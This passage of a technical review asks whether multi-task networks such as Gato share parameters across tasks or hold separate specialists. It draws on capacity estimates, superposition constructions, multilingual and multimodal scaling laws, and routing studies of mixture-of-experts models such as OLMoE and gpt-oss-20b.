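The argument still needs a lower limit on s, which information theory can supply for some tasks. A specialist must contain the information its task requires. If this comes to B bits that can't be worked out from anything else, and each parameter can hold at most c bits, the specialist needs at least B/c parameters.

Several groups have measured c. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on synthetic facts, such as the attributes of invented people, and calculated that the models stored 2 bits of this knowledge per parameter, even after the precision of each weight was cut to 8 bits. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store this much, and stored about half as much with 100 exposures. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter,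 from hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers measured capacity using random sequences, so that nothing in the data would help a model predict the rest.

Estimates of this figure vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. It also notes that each of its maximums is just the most that a trained network stored. A cautious calculation should use the higher figures for c, because they make the minimum specialist size smaller and the case for sharing harder to prove.

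Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts, and tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For about 50,000 facts, the most they tested, the network had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, the list of vectors that represent its tokens.

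With the token table included, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets above 1,500 facts, close to the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li. Leaving the table out would give about 150 bits per parameter, which would make it seem that thousands of specialists could fit into a tiny network. In this experiment every entity had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts and ended up holding 99% of all the parameters. The counting argument therefore has to include such tables in N.

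At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the full Gato could store between 490 and 880 kilobytes per task, and the smallest version between 33 and 59 kilobytes. These figures are inconclusive without a measurement of how many bits a good Atari policy contains. The bits-per-parameter estimates were also measured for facts and may not apply to skills.

The method can give a firm answer about facts. Suppose a language model can recall 100 million independent facts, each worth 20 bits, in any of 50 languages. The facts total 2 billion bits, which take up 1 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or 560 million at 3.6 bits. Fifty language specialists that shared nothing would each need their own copy, for a total of 50 billion or 28 billion parameters. If the model has only 10 billion, at least some of the stored facts must serve several languages. These numbers are invented, but developers could do the same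 calculation with real ones.

The capacity experiments also suggest why a shortage of parameters might push a network towards shared machinery. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise their training data until their capacity is full. With more data than that, they memorise individual examples less and start to generalise. Similarly, Basareh and colleagues found that, from 360 facts upwards, structured facts needed a narrower network than random ones. In one structured dataset, every relation worked both ways, as with siblings. In another, some facts followed from two others; for example, a parent's mother is a grandmother.

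But the saving appeared only with thorough tuning. With just the learning rate and batch size tuned, the structured datasets needed networks as wide as the random one did. A network can evidently fail to use what its tasks have in common, even when doing so would save space. Generalising within one task also doesn't require sharing between tasks, since a specialist can learn the rules of its own task and nothing else.

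### More features than neurons

A layer can store more features or small circuits than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Comparing the number of tasks with the number of neurons therefore doesn't work as an alternative to counting parameters.

A network can represent a feature as a direction in the joint activity of many neurons. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, the overlaps between their directions add a little noise, which later layers can tolerate. The number of features a layer can store this way grows exponentially with n.

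Computing with the features takes much more space. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The proof works by counting possibilities. Suppose a fixed architecture must be able to rearrange 1,000 inputs into any order, depending on its parameters. Each of the 1,000! orders needs a different setting of the parameters, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500, bits. This argument makes no assumption about how the network works. Adler and Shavit extended it to networks that make some errors, and concluded that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes.

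*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that the proof covers particular families of problems. Playing Atari isn't among them. The number of neurons is a much poorer guide than the number of parameters. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are compatible with a layer that has far fewer neurons than features.

### Packing whole specialists into one network

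Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the idea from single features to small networks. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) asks how many small networks, or circuits, one large network can contain if it uses only a few of them on any input. Let there be T circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network whose layers have D neurons, and let z be the number of circuits active at once. In its corrected form, the construction works as follows:

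1. Each neuron of a small circuit gets several neurons of the large layer, say six, which all hold a copy of its value. Most of the large neurons belong to many circuits, but no two circuit neurons have more than one large neuron in common.
2. The weights of each circuit go between its own sets of large neurons. The large network's weight matrix is the sum of the contributions from all T circuits.
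3. To read a circuit neuron's value, the next layer averages the six copies. If another active circuit has disturbed one copy, the average is off by only a sixth of the disturbance.
4. Active circuits leak a little signal into idle ones. Each circuit has a threshold, so that a ReLU neuron used only by idle circuits turns a small leak into zero and stops it from spreading.

Some noise gets through anyway, from active circuits to idle ones and back again in the next layer. Its typical size relative to the signal is about √(zTd²/D²), which has to stay well below 1. If no circuit may fail on any input, the condition becomes stricter, with z² in place of z and an extra logarithm. The largest possible number of circuits is then of the order of

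T ≈ D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

If D = 4,096 and d = 16, a layer that gives every circuit its own neurons has room for 4,096/16 = 256 circuits. With superposition and one active circuit, the formula gives 256² = 65,536. With four active at once, it gives 65,536/16 = 4,096, still 16 times as many as with dedicated neurons. With 16 active, it gives 256, the same as with dedicated neurons. These figures leave out the logarithm, which would reduce the 65,536 to roughly 7,400 if all the unknown constants were 1.

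The counting argument still holds when the network has 65,536 specialists instead of 256, because the added circuits use weights that were previously zero. Between two layers, the large network has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, weights, and each circuit needs 16² = 256. The 256 circuits with dedicated neurons use 65,536 weights in total. The other 99.6% are zero because they would connect one specialist's neurons to another's. Superposition uses those weights too. At 65,536 circuits, the total needed is 65,536 × 256, which is again about 16.8 million, so no weights are left for more circuits.

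No cleverer construction can do much better if the circuits are unrelated, because specifying each circuit takes a certain number of bits and the large network's parameters must hold the bits for all of them. *Circuits in Superposition* summarises this as "no superposition in parameter space". The inequality N ≥ Ks + r therefore holds to a good approximation, provided s measures the size of a circuit stored as compactly as the large network stores it.

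### The correction and the first tests

The 2024 version contained a mistake about how noise builds up across layers, and in its original design the errors soon grew too large. If nothing suppresses the noise, it grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is 16 in the example above. The 2025 correction changed how the circuits' neurons are spread over the large network and made the threshold in step 4 essential. It did not change the main conclusion that the number of circuits scales with the number of parameters, not the number of neurons.

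In a hand-coded test later that year, the researchers set the weights of a network with layers of 1,000 neurons so that it contained 557 circuits, each four neurons wide. If its switch was on, each circuit rotated a pair of numbers by its own fixed angle at every layer. The network held just over twice the 250 circuits that dedicated neurons would have allowed, but far fewer than the 62,500 that the formula allows without its logarithm.

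When one circuit was active at a time, all 557 beat a trivial guess on the first two of the five rotations, and the average circuit did so on four. When two were active, the first rotation was the only one on which every circuit beat the guess. When three were active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. Once the noise was strong enough to activate idle neurons, these produced more noise and activated others, which the researchers called a seizure. They thought that better error correction could keep the circuits stable for longer, but that fitting many more independent circuits into a network of this size would be very difficult.

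Results are much better when exactly one circuit is active at a time, as in a classifier that picks one specialist. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a design for this case that has no error. It divides the layer into D/d blocks and gives each specialist an ordered pair of them, such as block 3 and block 8. The input starts in block 3. A large negative bias silences every block of the next layer except block 8, so the weights from 3 to 8 carry out the specialist's first step. The result then returns to block 3 for the second step, and so on. With 256 blocks there are 256² = 65,536 pairs, and so the same number of specialists. The design needs two extra layers and a few hundred extra neurons for the labels. Gibson tested a similar network in one layer, with 16,384 random specialists.

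This takes the switching trick from the first section almost to its limit. No two specialists share a weight between blocks, yet each block is part of 511 specialists. A researcher who removed a single block would damage 511 tasks and might well conclude that the tasks shared machinery. The design receives the specialist's label as part of its input, whereas a real network would have to work out the label from the screen or the text, and r stands for that overhead.

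Training can also produce shared neurons where sharing isn't necessary. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute whether both inputs were on in each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 inputs, with only three inputs on at a time. The network gave each input a positive or negative weight at each neuron, with no visible pattern. It computed each answer by adding and subtracting the outputs of groups of neurons, so every neuron contributed to every answer. Even networks with enough neurons to give each pair its own still shared them. Although the 4,950 operations are all of one kind, unlike chatting and stacking blocks, the experiment clearly shows that a network with room for separate parts may not develop them.

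### How far to trust an estimate of s

The strength of the argument depends on s, and estimates of s tend to fall as researchers find smaller networks that do the same job, often by distilling a large one. Li cites an estimate that language models' ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard benchmarks. Anyone who had used the 2023 size as the minimum would have overestimated s tenfold, and could have claimed proof of sharing when separate specialists would have fitted.

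Li argues that this shrinkage affects skills but not facts. A better training method can make reasoning more compact, but the model still has to store the year a particular contest began, and picking one year from about 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found no significant improvement over time in how many obscure facts models of a given size could reproduce. Estimates of s based on facts should therefore remain valid. Gato's tasks mostly require skills, so an estimate based on DQN is much less secure.

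Another weakness is that K depends on how tasks are counted. Counting all of Gato's DeepMind Lab levels as one task, its BabyAI tasks as another, and the variants of its three simulated bodies as three reduces the total from 604 to 271. The 364-million version then has 1.34 million parameters per task, about twice the size of the 2013 DQN, so the apparent shortage disappears. The 79-million version has 292,000 per task, still less than half the size of that DQN. A specialist for all the DeepMind Lab levels may have to be larger than a specialist for one. Dividing a task more finely raises K without adding any work, because each piece needs a smaller specialist. The sum of the minimum specialist sizes is therefore safe to use only if the tasks have little in common. Otherwise, the number of parameters per task may be low only because the same task was listed many times.

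Even a firm result proves less than one might hope. If N is below Ks + r, some parameters serve more than one task, but these could be the ones that detect edges in an image or recognise common words. Suppose every specialist contains the same common part of size c, and the network stores it only once. The total is then Ks − (K − 1)c + r, so c must be at least

(Ks + r − N)/(K − 1).

If s were 1.69 million for all of Gato's tasks and r were negligible, the specialists in the 364-million-parameter version would need to share about 1.09 million parameters, or 65% of each specialist. The image-processing filters make up less than 5% of a DQN, so sharing only those would not be nearly enough.

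In a transformer, though, the split could be different. A shared stage of 60 million parameters, which turns images and text into useful features, plus 604 separate policies of 30,000 parameters each, comes to 78 million. That would fit into the smallest Gato. Most of the network's parameters would serve every task, but each policy it had learned would apply to only one. This is close to Sourbut's guess about Gato. Knowing the parameter count isn't enough to distinguish such a network from one that also shares strategies across tasks.

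## What each added task costs in parameters

Gato's parameter count can't show whether it is one network or many, because nobody knows how small its specialists could be. Researchers can get round this by training the same kind of network on different numbers of tasks and measuring how much larger it has to be to do each task equally well. If the network had a separate specialist for each task and the tasks were equally hard, its size would have to rise in proportion to the number of tasks, so a smaller rise is a sign that the tasks share parts of the network.

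The comparison is fair only if the old tasks get as much data and as many training steps as before when new ones are added. If either total is fixed, every new task leaves less for the others, and their results get worse however large the network is. The experimenter also has to train networks of several sizes to find the one that restores the original quality, since testing one size can only show that results get worse with more tasks. Quality usually means loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts data it hasn't seen.

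Most of these experiments start from a standard formula, called a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and researchers fit the other constants to their results. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little data.

### Languages

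Languages suit this experiment because the tasks are all of one kind and text is plentiful. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting their token tables. Most models learned two language pairs, with a fraction p of the examples from one pair and the rest from the other. Each pair had at least 600 million sentences, and training continued until the models had nearly stopped improving, so size was the main limit on how well they did.

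Fernandes and colleagues define a pair's effective parameters as the size of a model, trained on that pair alone, that would reach the same loss. In their fits, changing p changed only the constant A in the middle term. If A₁ is its value for a model trained on one pair, and Aₚ its value at weight p, then

effective parameters = (A₁/Aₚ)^(1/α) × N.

With α = 0.3, for example, a constant 23% higher than A₁ means that the pair has the equivalent of about half the network's parameters. If a network consisted of two separate specialised parts, each as efficient as a model of its own, their effective parameters could add up to at most N. A higher total would therefore indicate sharing.

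For translation out of English, a language pair with weight p in a model with N parameters did about as well as a separate model of size pN. At even weights, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters translated into German about as well as a German-only model with 500 million. Replacing Chinese with French as the other language made no clear difference, although French is much closer to German. For translation into English, the pairs clearly helped each other. Fernandes and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the output was always English or because networks can share the work of reading several languages more easily than the work of writing them.

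The benefit was greatest for pairs with little weight. At a weight of 5%, German had more than three times its proportional share of the network when translating out of English, and more than six times when translating into English. Six times 5% is 30%, so if the other pair still had the use of 95%, the shares would add up to 125%, which separate specialists couldn't reach. For the largest models, the figures at this weight rely partly on extrapolated learning curves.

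If the number of parameters needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks, that doesn't prove the specialists are separate, either. Two languages could use the same parameters throughout and interfere with each other just enough to cancel the benefit of sharing.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied much larger sets of languages. They trained language models of 11 sizes, from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of up to 50 languages in equal amounts. Their formula adds the number of languages, K, to both terms:

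L = E + A K^φ/N^α + B K^ψ/D^β,

where D is now the amount of data in each language. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that more languages need a larger network, and the negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less data of its own, because the others help.

When K grows by a factor of r, N must grow by a factor of r^(φ/α) to keep the middle term constant, and D must change by a factor of r^(ψ/β) to keep the last term constant. Longpre and colleagues calculate that four times as many languages require 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much total data. These figures imply exponents of about 0.24 for N and −0.27 for D, which give the other rows of this table.

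| Growth in number of languages | Parameters if languages are separate | Parameters by the fitted formula | Data per language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 4 times | 1.4 times | 68% of the original |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1.7 times | 53% |
| 50 times | 50 times | 2.6 times | 34% |

A model with 1 billion parameters that covers 10 languages could therefore cover 40 if it grew to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas separate specialist models would need 4 billion in total.

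The amount of data per language falls in this calculation, but the same formula can be applied with that amount held constant. If the original model had the best balance of size and data for its training compute, the formula predicts that it hardly needs to grow when the number of languages quadruples, because the other languages' data makes up for the lost capacity. This prediction deserves limited weight because it comes from a fitted curve, not a trained model. It does show that, with equal data per language, the number of parameters needed grows far more slowly than the number of languages.

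Part of the saving comes from the token table. Longpre and colleagues use one table of about 64,000 tokens for all languages and count its parameters in N. The table makes up about 90% of their smallest model but less than 3% of their 8-billion-parameter model, so it can't explain the saving in large models.

If one-language models waste no parameters, the fitted cost implies that four specialists fitting into 1.4 times the space of one must share at least 87% of their parameters. As with Gato, though, the shared parameters need not include any used for reasoning or planning. If reasoning took up 5% of a one-language model, a four-language model could keep four separate copies of that part, share the rest, and be only 1.15 times as large. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which depend mainly on spelling, grammar and common phrases. Researchers have to look for common features inside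 the model to find out whether languages also share reasoning or planning.

Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other in models with 2 billion parameters, on a scale where zero means that the second language neither helps nor harms. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so script did make a difference here. The harm was smaller in larger models. When a model learns both languages from the start, this harm doesn't necessarily mean that they share weights, because splitting the network into separate halves would also leave each language with less room.

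Other experiments have held the data per language fixed. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that adding languages need not hurt performance on the earlier ones if those keep the same number of tokens. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which studied models that process text as images, found that scores on the original languages fell on all five benchmarks as the number of languages grew, even though every language kept the same data and training compute. A larger version recovered all the losses and beat the smaller models on every benchmark, so its size is only an upper limit on the number of parameters needed to make up for the added languages.

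The strongest counter-evidence comes from a narrower task, turning informal spellings into standard ones. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), a fixed-size model's performance fell by about 40% once it covered 12 languages, even though total training data grew with the number of languages. With total data capped, it fell by 52%. The experiment couldn't separate a shortage of parameters from interference or less training on each language, so it doesn't show how much larger the model would have to be to avoid the drop.

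In theory, part of what a model needs for each added task could take very few parameters. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. If its size were exactly proportional to that logarithm, going from 10 languages to 100 would double it. But the proof covers only how the vectors are arranged. A model also has to store each language's vocabulary and irregular forms, which can't be compressed in the same way.

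### Text, images and sound

Fifty languages are still versions of the same task. Text, images and sound have less in common, so they are a better guide to a system like Gato.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven types of data, including speech, code and descriptions of molecules. For a model trained on two types, they fitted

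L = ½(L₁ + L₂) − C + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, C is the most that the two types can help each other, and D is the total amount of data. The last two terms measure how much the two types compete, which decreases as the model and its data grow. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where competition and benefit cancel out the competition barrier. For speech and text, they predicted that reaching it with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier.

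Reaching the barrier is a much stricter test than showing that speech and text share something. Aghajanyan and colleagues compared the joint model with two separate models that each had the full N parameters. At the barrier, the joint model matches the two separate models, so the second type of data requires no extra parameters. To show sharing, a joint model would only have to beat two models of half its size, which could happen well below 28 billion parameters.

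Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted a different formula to 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts networks, which had up to 8.3 billion total parameters. If a data type makes up a fraction h of the training tokens, its effective parameters are

N × e^(c(1 − h)).

The constant c is −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for sound. One of the mixtures Khandelwal and colleagues trained on had 100 billion tokens of text and 25 billion each of images and sound. For this mixture, the formula gives text the use of 86% of the network, images 49% and sound 21%. These add up to 156%, far more than the 100% that separate specialists could have. The team also looked at which experts the tokens went to, and found no division by data type.

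These shares aren't directly comparable with those for translation. Fernandes and colleagues counted all harm from the other language as lost parameters, while Khandelwal and colleagues counted some of the harm from other data types as lost data. In the same mixture, the image tokens are worth only about 69% of their actual number, mostly because of interference from text. The formula also becomes unreliable for mixtures unlike those in the experiments. If a data type has 10% of the tokens, the formula assigns it 19% of the network for sound, 47% for images and 66% for text. The text figure is a long extrapolation, because text made up at least half of every fitted mixture that included it.

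In the newer law, unlike the older one, interference between text and images never turns into benefit as the network grows. The law's constants are the same at every size, and the harm only shrinks. The effect also depends on what the model has to do with the images. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted two image tasks separately, they found that text helped the model understand images but interfered with generating them, a difference that a single figure for "text and images" hides.

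The turning point may also depend on how researchers assemble the data. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) kept the total amount of each data type fixed and varied the number of paired examples, which contain both types, such as a photograph with a question about it. In one task, the model saw one digit, heard another, and had to give the last digit of their sum. Its accuracy stayed at chance until it had about 2,900 pairs, and extra unpaired images or recordings didn't help. The studies behind earlier scaling laws never varied pairing on its own, so a barrier at 28 billion parameters may be specific to one dataset.

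Ma and Narayanan also describe an experiment by Shukor and colleagues on 457 image-text models. Small models did better when they processed images and text together from the start, but architecture made little difference in large ones. This fits the idea that sharing matters most when parameters are scarce.

Results on control tasks are mixed. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), humanoid robots did better on average when one network learned four tasks at once, and better still with nine, for the same total number of training steps. In *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025), adding tasks lowered the performance of a network that learned from recordings, and making it larger than about 20 million parameters brought no meaningful improvement. A shortage of space for separate specialists can't explain this, since extra parameters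 would then have helped. Something in the training must have limited performance, and in such a case the effect of adding a task can't be expressed as a number of parameters.

### One large network or several small ones

Another way to test whether parameters are more effective in a single network is to divide a fixed number of them among several networks. Most such experiments use ensembles, in which every network learns all the tasks and the system averages their predictions.

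Early results were mixed. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019) divided about 815,000 parameters among as many as 256 tiny networks. Trained independently, these did much worse than a single large network, but training them jointly nearly closed the gap. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) suggested that several networks are better than one when parameters are plentiful, but worse when they are scarce. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found cases where several medium-sized networks beat a large one, even with fairly small parameter budgets. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) found that an ensemble and a single large network perform about equally well.

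For language models, one large network still usually has a lower loss than an ensemble of smaller ones if there is enough data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares single models with pairs and triples that have the same total parameters, training data and training compute. An ensemble does better only if averaging lowers the loss by more than a larger network would. Most of the ensembles did worse, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. The benefit of averaging falls slowly with model size N, roughly as N to the power of −0.08 to −0.20, while the benefit of a larger network falls faster. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore predict that ensembles will do better beyond some size, as some already do on specialised data such as chess games and chemical formulas.

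Ensembles have a clearer advantage when data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on computation. They estimated that a single network could never get below a loss of 3.43, however large it was. Averaging ever more networks of 300 million parameters would bring the loss down to 3.34, or to 3.27 with better settings. Three such networks were enough to beat the single network's limit.

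*The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) makes an even stronger case for groups of models. Its fitted curves level off at a loss of 1.25 for groups and 2.21 for single models. However, the comparison favours groups, because each curve follows the best results at a given total size, and the researchers had far more combinations of 2 to 71 models to choose from than single models.

None of this directly tests a system in which a classifier sends each request to one specialist. The members of an ensemble all learn the same things, which wastes parameters, whereas specialists would divide the work. Averaging the members' outputs helps because they make different mistakes, but a system that uses only one specialist per request doesn't get this benefit.

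The translation experiments come closer to the right comparison because they compare a joint model with separate models for each language pair. At even weights, separate models of the same total size would translate out of English about as well as the joint model, but the joint model would translate into English better. If training simply favoured whichever design had the lower loss, it would favour sharing for translation into English and neither design strongly for translation out of English.

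But training doesn't always find the best use of a network's parameters, so it won't necessarily produce the design with the lower loss. Kim and colleagues trained one network of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight networks of the same size. The single network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size trained in the ordinary way. A network of 300 million parameters could therefore represent a better solution than the one ordinary training had found using the same text.

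## Networks with a built-in router: what their experts specialise in

A mixture-of-experts network looks more like a classifier choosing among specialists than any other single network does. If any architecture can reveal how a network divides its work between tasks, this one should. Researchers can check by recording which experts the router picks for each token.

### Why eight experts are not eight models

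OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, has 24 layers. In each layer, according to Lasy and colleagues, a router picks four of 32 experts for every token. It can do this in

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960 ways.

Each layer makes a new choice from its own experts, so a token could take any of 35,960²⁴ paths through the 24 layers, or about 2 × 10¹⁰⁹. The network will use only a tiny fraction of these paths, but routing is clearly different from choosing one model out of 32.

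Mixtral-8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI described in 2024, has eight experts in every layer, although its name suggests eight models with 7 billion parameters each. Each layer picks two experts for each token, which allows 28 pairs per layer, and the tokens in one short sentence can use all eight experts between them.

The router also divides its weight among the experts it chooses. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports on three models that handle both text and images. In each model, the top-ranked expert received no more than half of the routing weight on average. The weights were more concentrated for text than for images, but differed little between medicine, mathematics and satellite images.

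### Load balancing

Without a correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn very little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a load-balancing term to the training loss. For a network that picks one expert per token, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, write it as

load-balancing loss = E × Σ pₑfₑ, summed over all experts e.

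E is the number of experts, fₑ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert e, and pₑ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and an even spread, every pₑ and fₑ is ¼, and the loss is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. It rises to 2 if two experts each get half of the tokens, and to 4 if one expert gets them all. Training adds a small multiple of this number to the ordinary loss, which pushes the router towards using all the experts.

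The term depends only on how many tokens each expert gets, not on what the tokens are about. Lasy and colleagues argue that it can hinder experts from specialising in whole subjects, because when a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router can balance the load only by spreading each subject over many experts. The argument is probably weaker for OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts per layer, because its batches contain 4 million tokens and are likely to cover many subjects. A balanced load doesn't show that the experts divide the work sensibly, since a router could also balance the load by sending tokens to experts at random.

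### The search for subject experts

Jiang and colleagues, who built Mixtral, tested whether its experts specialised by subject. They used the Pile, a large collection of text in labelled subsets such as scientific papers, program code and medical abstracts, and measured how much of each expert's work came from each subset. The shares varied little between experts, and the team concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

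Lasy and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets. For each expert, they divided each subset's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all the text. An expert used equally for all subjects scores 1 for every subset, while a specialist scores far above 1 for its own subset and near 0 for the others. Some experts had very high scores for particular subsets, such as code or scientific papers, but most scores in the early, middle and late layers they examined were close to 1.

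This test would miss an expert that specialises in something found in several subsets, such as numbers, which appear in papers, code and court rulings. Lasy and colleagues therefore also looked at much smaller units, which they call micro-domains. Text contains far more of these than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. An expert's micro-domains would be related, as anatomy and diseases are, under the domain specialisation hypothesis, and unrelated under the superposed specialisation hypothesis.

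To find the micro-domains, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a few active features from a very large set (131,072 for gpt-oss-20b). They estimated which features contributed most to each expert's selection and kept the top 20. A language model then described every feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

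If an expert had a single coherent domain, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. Twenty random features would occupy 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰), or about 16.6, clusters on average. Each expert's features actually occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

These results are strong evidence against each expert having one narrow topic. They are weaker evidence against experts specialising in broad domains, because a field such as medicine could span several of the 50 clusters. The chance figure of 16.6 also assumes that all clusters are the same size. If ten of them held 80% of the features, 20 random features would occupy only about 12 clusters, close to the 11 occupied by the experts' features. Lasy and colleagues interpret the gap between 11 and 16.6 as a sign that experts keep some common theme, but unequal clusters could explain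 most of it.

Some of the resulting descriptions pair unrelated topics. One expert responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". Lasy and colleagues suggest that such pairings are useful, as in other forms of superposition. Recipes rarely contain C++ code, so one expert can store what it needs for both with little risk of interference. If they are right, each expert may contain many small specialists.

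### Narrow operations

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as far more coherent. They studied three models, including OLMoE. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed a token's vector the most, along with the words it made more likely at those moments. One language model summarised these in a one-sentence label, and a second used the label to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were.

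Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The labels mostly name operations rather than subjects. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes chemical names from fragments such as "amine". A few experts come close to specialising in a subject, such as one for patents and legal documents and one for the provinces and districts of Iran.

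To check this without labels, Herbst and colleagues divided OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In the late layers, the experts differed sharply from the average, and the difference was much larger with 5,000 narrow clusters than with ten broad ones. Part of that increase comes from the measure itself, because finer categories tend to increase the difference between two distributions. The sharp rise in the late layers is better evidence, because they used the same clusters at every depth.

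The researchers also wrote new sentences to match the labels of 30 experts. For example, an expert might need to respond to "the" in "the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the right word, and often the largest. The router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, but this is less impressive than it looks because OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts per token, so the average expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens anyway.

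Lasy and colleagues dispute the labels' high scores. When half of the test passages are positive, a scorer that always answers "active" gets 0.67. They applied the same labelling method in a stricter test, where only 15% of the passages were positive and always answering "active" would get 0.26. The labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the score was exactly zero because the descriptions were too narrow. Descriptions based on 45 features per expert scored 0.49 and 0.60 on the two models, respectively.

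Both teams could be right about what they measured. Herbst and colleagues looked at the moments when an expert has its greatest effect. It may well do one recognisable thing at those moments, but this method misses its secondary jobs. Lasy and colleagues also included the much more common moments when the router selects an expert that then contributes less, so their method gives weight to many occasions on which the expert hardly matters. Neither team found that a typical expert handles a whole subject such as biology.

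### Experts that every subject uses

Some experts may be generalists. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined OLMoE and two other models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. In the layers they show in detail, a group of two to five experts, which they call a standing committee, received 30% to 71% of the routing weight in all or nearly all domains. Its members responded consistently to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

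The questions may exaggerate this effect, because the team mostly recorded the routing at the last token of each one. If every question ends with the same request for an answer, the router should pick similar experts whatever the subject. This would also explain how a few experts can dominate despite load balancing, which only requires even use across all the training data.

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the researchers switched off the committee in a single layer. Correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the damage affected the model's ability to answer at all, as well as its knowledge of the subjects. The researchers did not compare this with switching off random experts, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the committee.

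*PreMoE* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 256 experts per layer. The paper ranked the experts by usefulness in each domain and measured how much the lists for different domains overlapped. Two random lists of k experts would share k/256 of their members on average, and the last column of this table shows that figure.

| Experts on each list | Overlap between domains | Overlap by chance |
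| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 80–86% | 50% |
| 16 | 28–42% | 6% |
| 2 | 4–16% | 0.8% |

Here the highest-ranked experts are mostly specific to a domain, whereas in the standing committees the shared experts rank highest. The two analyses used different models and rankings, and multiple-choice questions may favour shared experts. The length of the list alone can also change the conclusion. Lists of 128 experts would suggest that the domains share nearly everything, while lists of two would suggest that they share very little, although even the short lists overlap more than chance would predict.

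### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

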